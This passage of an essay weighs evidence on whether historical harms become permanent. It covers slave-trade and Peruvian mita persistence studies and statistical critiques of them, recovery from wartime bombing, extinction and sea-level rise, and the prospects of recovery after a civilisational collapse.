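He then divided each country's total by its land area and compared the result with income per person in 2000 across 52 countries. The countries that lost the most people tended to be the poorest. An increase of one standard deviation in slave exports (a typical difference between countries) was associated with income 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations lower, with both measured on logarithmic scales. If the relationship is causal, one of his estimates implies that a country with the average income of $1,249 would have had an income of $1,864 had its slave exports been one standard deviation lower.

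Nunn argues that slave traders took more people from prosperous places than from places that were already poor. The areas with the densest populations in 1400, a rough sign of prosperity, tended to lose the most people. Portuguese traders needed partners with markets and a working government, and found them in the kingdom of Kongo, while people in what is now Gabon resisted them violently for centuries.

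He also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves. Distance affected how many people the traders took, and if it affected modern income in no other way, it can help isolate the effect of the trade. This test produced the same result.

In Nunn's account, raids turned neighbouring villages against one another. To defend themselves, people kidnapped others and traded them to Europeans for weapons, which made everyone less safe and increased the demand for weapons. Historians call this the gun–slave cycle. It sustained itself for generations but did not outlast the demand for slaves. Weak states and ethnic divisions may have persisted, and Nunn finds that his data are consistent with both.

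### Forced labour on one side of a line

Melissa Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a harm with a clearer geographic boundary. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government made certain districts send a seventh of their working-age men to the mines every year, under a system called the mita. Other nearby districts were exempt.

Dell used regression discontinuity to compare places on either side of the old mita boundary. Villages a short walk apart probably had similar soil and weather, so the mita is a likely cause of any sharp difference in living standards at the boundary. She found that the mita lowers household consumption in the affected districts today by around 25 per cent and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points.

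*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* traces the effect through land ownership and public services. The mita districts historically had fewer large landowners and less schooling. The paper also reports that they are less well connected to roads today and that their residents are much more likely to be subsistence farmers. A new road could remove part of such a disadvantage within a few years, so this evidence suggests that the harm has lasted more because people left it unrepaired than because nobody could repair it.

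The study also compares places, whose residents may have changed. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, used surnames to look for old migration across the same boundary, assuming that a community keeps the same surnames unless people move. They found 47 per cent fewer surnames in mita districts than in the others, and 65 per cent fewer that occur in only one district. If many families fled the draft, their descendants may now live in Lima or in an exempt district, and be richer or poorer than the people Dell measured. Whether a district stayed poor therefore doesn't establish whether the families harmed there did.

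### The argument over the statistics

Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so data on 250 towns may contain much less information than data on 250 unrelated cases. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns scattered across a square and gave each town two random numbers, one "historical" and one "modern". Nearby towns got similar numbers, but the two sets were unrelated. A standard test should find a significant connection in about 5 per cent of such simulations. Without a correction for geography, it found one in 38 per cent.

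They then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They added controls for broad geographical patterns, such as a steady change from north to south, and allowed for similarity between neighbours. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The problem is worse for some findings in the studies of slavery and the mita than for others. The table gives p-values, the chances of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, so lower values are stronger evidence. It includes a later paper by Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, which links the slave trades to mistrust in Africa today.

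| Finding | Original method | With simple geographical controls | With Conley and Kelly's full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades and income | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.09 or 0.24, depending on the correction for neighbours |
| Slave trades and mistrust | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Mita and living standards | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove individual studies. Other results in the same papers may hold up better, and an effect that fails the test may still exist. They write that history's legacies could be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". In an earlier paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by over half.

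Hans-Joachim Voth's *Persistence* (2020) replies to the early versions of this criticism. Voth co-wrote one of the studies at issue, on the medieval roots of Nazi violence against Jews. He concedes that researchers often credit the wrong cause or try many tests until one works, but he questions the statistical critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He wants researchers to study when it breaks down. In the published version, he also urges them to take economic geography seriously as a rival to cultural explanations. For example, a port may stay rich for centuries because it has a good harbour, whatever its people believe.

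More recent work has brought the two sides closer on method. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson's *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024) showed that when nearby places are similar enough, regressions can produce false findings even after the usual corrections. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (2026), Becker, Boll and Voth published software that detects the problem and adjusts for it. Voth, a prominent defender of persistence studies, is therefore helping other researchers test them more strictly.

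The evidence for the slave-trade finding is weaker than it was, but the finding remains plausible, partly because the historical record of broken states doesn't depend on the regression. The figure of 25 per cent for the mita is much less certain than it looks. *Persistence a critical review* (2023), on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, separates whether old differences persist from whether the data can identify their cause and whether culture transmits them. A study could correctly find that differences persist but be wrong that its data identify the cause and that culture transmits them.

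### What centuries of data could prove

Even perfect studies of this kind could not settle whether harms are permanent. Suppose 100 peoples were each harmed two centuries ago and none has recovered. If the chance of recovery were 1.5 per cent per century, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no recoveries, so by the usual 5 per cent standard the records would rule out only higher chances of recovery. A harm with a 1.5 per cent chance of ending per century lasts about 6,700 years on average, far short of a million years.

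A harm with a constant chance of reversal has at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if that chance is below about 0.007 per cent per century. Ruling out a higher chance would require records of about 21,600 peoples who were harmed independently and did not recover within 200 years, which is about three times the number of living languages (about 7,000).

A single measurement also cannot show whether a harm is fading. Suppose a harmed region was 40 per cent poorer than its neighbours in 1900 and 25 per cent poorer in 2000. If the gap keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it will reach 1 per cent in just under 700 years. If the gap had instead been 15 per cent in 1900, a gap of 25 per cent in 2000 would suggest that the harm was getting worse. To judge whether a harm is likely to be permanent, researchers need to measure the gap at several dates.

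### Cities and districts that recovered

Studies of wartime bombing often find quick recoveries. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein examined Japanese cities, including 66 where American bombing in the Second World War had destroyed almost half of the buildings. They found that the typical city had regained its former size relative to the others within about 15 years, and that even Hiroshima eventually returned to its earlier path of growth. These recoveries are evidence against the theory that people live in big cities mainly because other people already live there, which implies that a large enough shock could shrink a city permanently.

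Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland did a similar study of Vietnam, *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2011). They compared 584 districts, some of which American aircraft had bombed far more heavily than others. They found no lasting damage from the bombing to local consumption, literacy, infrastructure or population density as of 2002, and no increase in poverty.

Recovery from wartime bombing is a good reason not to infer permanent harm from the scale of destruction. It doesn't refute the studies of slavery and forced labour, because the harms were so different. Bombing lasted a few years and mostly destroyed things that people knew how to rebuild, and governments survived to pay for the work. The slave trades lasted nearly five centuries and helped to destroy governments. These differences may explain why the harm from bombing faded faster, but the cases differ in too many other ways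 to be sure.

Comparisons within a country also miss any effect the war had on the whole country. If bombing made every district in Vietnam 10 per cent poorer, including those that no bomb hit, a comparison between districts would not detect the loss. A city like Hiroshima can also regain its population without its survivors regaining what they lost, because newcomers count towards the recovery as much as survivors do.

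Averages can hide lasting harm to the worst-affected groups. Suppose that a war ruins a hundred communities. Fifty years later, 90 of them are 5 per cent richer than they would have been without the war, and the other ten are 45 per cent poorer. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the harm had ended (0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 55 = 100), but it might be permanent for those ten communities.

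An average finding of lasting harm can mislead because the effect may differ between regions. When Conley and Kelly divided the data from the studies they examined into a few large regions, about two thirds of the studies had at least one region where the effect was the opposite of the overall result. In one study, this was true of every region. Researchers looking for permanent harm have to check which groups recovered and whether the others were still improving.

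### Extinct species and rising seas

Biology and physics offer stronger evidence of irreversibility, because scientists often know why a loss cannot be undone and need not wait to see whether it lasts. The last passenger pigeon died in 1914, so the species could no longer breed. Genetic engineering has so far done little to reverse extinction. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences presented three pups as dire wolves, a species that died out thousands of years ago, but they were grey wolves with 20 gene edits.

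The chance of recovering from a harm can drop suddenly to almost nothing, as it does when a species goes from near-extinction to extinction. Hunters reduced the American bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand, and there are now several hundred thousand. If they had killed the last few hundred, the additional loss in numbers would have been tiny, but no later effort could have brought the bison back.

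The sea is a case of slow reversal. It responds to warming over thousands of years, because heat takes a long time to reach the deep ocean and ice sheets take a long time to melt. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated the rise over the next 2,000 years for several levels of warming, though with low confidence:

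| Peak warming above pre-industrial levels | Rise in average sea level over 2,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 2 to 3 metres |
| 2 °C | 2 to 6 metres |
| 5 °C | 19 to 22 metres |

The sea rose about 20 centimetres between 1901 and 2018. Chris Stokes and colleagues concluded in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025) that even if warming stayed at its recent level of about 1.2 °C, the sea would probably rise by several metres over the coming centuries. Much of this rise may be unavoidable unless people cool the planet again, and ice sheets would take far longer to regrow than to melt.

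For people on a low atoll, a loss that lasts several thousand years is effectively permanent. But even this loss may be temporary over a billion years, because ice sheets could grow and melt many times in that period.

A permanent physical change also need not cause a permanent harm. Millions of people in the Netherlands live comfortably below sea level behind dikes, and a village that loses its main fish to extinction may learn to farm. Evidence that a harm's cause is irreversible is therefore not enough to show that the harm is permanent. There must also be evidence that people cannot adapt, which is easier to find for an atoll with no higher ground than for a rich country with a long coast. Harms can also outlast their causes, as with the mita, which ended in 1812 but may still be stunting children's growth.

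### Whether civilisation would recover

A global collapse is the closest thing to a lasting harm that might never end for humanity as a whole, but nobody has observed one. Regional collapses are common in history, and people usually rebuilt, though sometimes only after a very long time. Ancient Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants. After the western empire fell, the city shrank to some tens of thousands, and it did not pass a million again until the twentieth century. In the year 900, four centuries after the empire fell, a Roman would have had reason to think the decline was permanent.

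In a 2020 post on the EA Forum, Luisa Rodriguez argued that a global collapse would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even if it killed most of humanity. She reasoned that survivors would live in many separate places, and that stored food and other supplies would give them time to learn to produce their own. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill is similarly hopeful about recovery, but shares Bostrom's worry that survivors would lack easily reached coal.

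History gives better evidence that survivors of a collapse could return to farming than that they could industrialise again. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors would probably manage it again, especially with domesticated crops to start from. Industrialisation began only once and then spread, so we can't tell from history whether it was nearly inevitable or very lucky. Survivors would have books and scrap metal that eighteenth-century inventors lacked, but less coal that is easy to mine.

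Recovery from a collapse could be very unlikely in any one century and still be likely eventually. Suppose a farming world has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of industrialising again, which would take 100,000 years on average, and a 0.01 per cent chance per century of dying out from natural causes. It would recover before dying out about ten times in eleven. With the same extinction risk, permanent collapse becomes the more likely outcome only if the chance of recovery falls below 0.01 per cent per century. A collapse is therefore unlikely to be permanent unless some special obstacle prevents recovery.

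Bostrom mentions one candidate, a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that nobody can erase from human knowledge. Every new civilisation would then be in danger once it was advanced enough to use the discovery. This would keep the chance of recovery low for as long as the knowledge lasted, and might also cause repeated collapses.

Bostrom also makes a more abstract argument. If civilisations commonly collapsed and recovered many times, with similar populations each time, most people would live in later cycles, but we live in the first. He takes this as a hint that extinction or transformation may be more likely than one would naively suppose. The inference depends on treating ourselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, which many philosophers reject, so it adds little to the evidence from farming and coal.

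### What would count as evidence of lock-in

A small chance that a harm is permanent can affect its expected length more than all the evidence on how long harms usually last. Suppose someone is 98 per cent sure that a harm has a constant 1 per cent chance of ending each century, and gives a 2 per cent chance to its lasting for the next billion years. Its expected length is about 20 million years, and all but about 10,000 of those years come from the 2 per cent chance. Evidence about that chance is therefore more useful than another century of data on incomes.

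The most direct evidence that a lasting harm is becoming permanent would be repeated attempts at repair that succeed less and less often. Suppose a people starts language schools in ten villages in each of three generations. Children become fluent in six villages in the first generation, three in the second, and none in the third, after the old speakers have died. If the schools were equally good each time, this suggests that the chance of reversal is falling. If nobody had tried to teach the language, its decline over three generations would not be evidence of this, however few speakers remained.

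Researchers could also list what repairing a harm would require and check whether any of it is permanently lost. Hebrew had no native speakers for more than 1,500 years, but people kept reading and writing it, and in the late nineteenth century families began raising children in it again. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language has died, the lack of records is better evidence that the loss is permanent than a thousand years without speakers would be.

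A process that sustains itself is weaker evidence of permanence, because it may depend on something outside it. The gun–slave cycle, for example, needed foreign buyers. Showing that a tyranny or an economic trap is locked in would require showing that it would survive the changes most likely to end it, such as a new technology, a split among the rulers or the loss of a trading partner. Forecasts of permanent rule through AI rest partly on the claim that AI could protect a regime from such changes.

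Many past tyrannies ended because outsiders intervened, as the Allied armies did against Nazi Germany. A regime that controlled the whole world would face no outsiders, so the rate at which past tyrannies fell may overstate the chance that a global one would fall.

When a harm falls on one people, many outsiders usually remain who could help. For example, neighbours who took a people's land could return it next year, though they may refuse for a thousand years. Evidence that they will keep refusing is evidence about politics, and a single change of government could end the refusal. It is evidence that the harm is permanent only if the delay destroys something that no later government could restore.
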